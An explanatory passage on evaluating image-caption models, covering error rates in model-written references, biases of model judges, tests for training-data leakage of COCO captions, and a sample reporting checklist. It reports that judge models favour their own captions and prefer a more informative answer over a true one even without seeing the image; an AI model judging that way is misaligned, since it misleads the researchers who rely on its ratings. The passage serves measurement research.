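A current model can write a long reference cheaply, but the reference may contain the model's mistakes. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 model-written sentences describing images, some from COCO's 2017 validation set. About 26.6% of the sentences from ShareGPT's captioner, an older model, contained an error. The rate was 6.5% for the best captioner, which the paper identifies as GPT-5 in one place and Gemini 3 in another. Even at 6.5%, a ten-sentence description has a 49% chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent.

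One compromise is to have people correct a model's draft. In *GroundCap* (2025), editors saw a model's caption beside the image, with detected objects highlighted, and they added overlooked objects and removed wrong ones. This saves time and keeps the style uniform, but it also draws the editors' attention to what the detector found, so an object that both the model and the detector missed will probably stay missing. Editors reviewed only 344 captions this way.

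Models also rate accuracy imperfectly. Saito and colleagues had models rate each sentence for accuracy. The scores below are the percent chance that a model rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 50.

| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
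| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

Judge models are worst at catching the mistakes of strong captioners, which are the models a new test most needs to compare. They also favour their own captions. GPT-4o rated its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama 4's incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2 on its own captions is weaker evidence of favouritism, because no other judge scored above 62.2 on them. Newer models have since replaced all three judges and may do better, but newer captioners' mistakes may also be subtler.

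The judges were worst at spotting wrong counts and wrong directions. They also gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a description, whether or not those sentences were correct. Averaging two judges of similar strength helped in most cases, usually by two to five points.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models used as judges often prefer the more informative answer to the true one. In its example, a model chose an answer that named a park, but when asked directly, it replied that the image did not show the name. Removing the image barely changed the judges' performance. Test designers can run the same check, since a judge that gives the same verdicts without the image isn't comparing the caption with the picture. They also need to control for length. *NOBODY Was There* matched the lengths of paired captions because people and models both prefer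 longer texts.

Question-based tests limit the judge's freedom. *CapProbe* has 25,650 questions about 346 images, or about 74 per image, and its judge can answer "uncertain". This separates omissions from errors, though the split still depends on the judge. *CaptionQA* warns that scores from judges that compare captions directly can change with the prompt or the provider's model, and that rewarding thoroughness encourages bloated captions. *RubiCap* (2026), a paper on training caption models, avoids relying on any single judge by reporting pairwise verdicts, question answering, overlap scores and a human comparison.

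All of these still need to be checked against human votes, which don't take prohibitively long to collect. CapArena's 6,522 votes took 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours.

### Models that have trained on the test

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes COCO's defence against leakage as fixed splits, hidden test labels and a central scoring server. These measures date from a time when researchers chose their training data by hand. They don't help when a model trains on huge web collections and researchers test it on the public validation images.

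Many of COCO's 2014 validation images are also in its 2017 training set, which is the clearest evidence of exposure. CHAIR is usually computed on 500 random images from the 2014 validation set, and on average at least 438 of them should be in the 2017 training set.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, looked for signs that models had memorized captions. They hid a word in a caption and asked the model to supply it from the image. Then they translated the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning, and repeated the test. A model that does clearly worse on the reworded caption may have memorized the original.

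The method can detect a deliberate leak. When Song and colleagues added 1,000 nocaps validation captions to a model's training data, the drop in its score after rewording grew from 0.9 points to between 3.4 and 6.1. They also trained one model with COCO's 2017 training captions and one without. On COCO's validation captions, the score dropped by 3.2 points for the first model and 0.6 for the second. The first model had not trained on those validation captions, so its larger drop may come from having learned COCO's usual phrasing, which is enough to raise its score against COCO references.

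Their results for released models are less conclusive. GPT-4o dropped by 3.7 points on COCO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 2.2, while some open models improved. GPT-4o got 23.1% of the captions right only in the original wording, so it must have got 19.4% right only in the new wording. With that many changes in both directions, a difference on 1,000 captions has a standard error of about two points. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped more, by 5.3 points, on Vintage, a newer collection that the researchers included for contrast.

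New photographs are the safest way to avoid testing models on images they were trained on, as long as the photographs stay private. Cheng and colleagues chose DOCCI partly because its pictures were newer than most models' training data, but the collection has been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on it. At the annotation speed of Localized Narratives, describing 300 private photographs would take about 12 hours. If the test has to use COCO, the 2017 validation images are at least not in the 2017 training set.

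### A worked reporting checklist

The example below is an invented test of how truthful and complete a model's captions are. The counts include each category once per caption.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Split | 500 random images from the 2017 validation set, with their image numbers |
| Prompt | "Describe this image in one paragraph", no length limit |
| Caption length | 62 words on average |
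| References | Five per image, used only to decide which objects are present |
| Labels that define truth | Masks and reference captions together, 80 categories, with the synonym list |
| Label version | COCO-ReM masks, the corrected version |
| Hallucination | 60 of 1,200 object mentions (5.0%), and 55 of 500 captions (11%, standard error 1.4 points) |
| Omission | Captions name 1,140 of the 1,500 categories present (76%) |
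| Model judge | None. Otherwise its name, version and prompt, and its results without the image |

Researchers running a yes-or-no test would state that their labels are RePOPE's corrected answers. For a test of caption style, they would report CIDEr along with the number of references and a human score for the same images.

One person can check all 60 flagged mentions in an afternoon. Suppose that 18 of the objects turn out to be in the image and another nine mentions don't claim that the object is present, as in "a good spot for a dog". That leaves 33 errors, or 2.8% of mentions. This rate could be too low, because checking only the flagged mentions can only remove errors. The person should also check a sample of the 1,140 mentions that passed. If one in 100 is wrong, that adds about 11 errors and brings the rate to 3.7%. This correction is rough because it relies on one error in 100, so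 the report should also give the original 5.0%.
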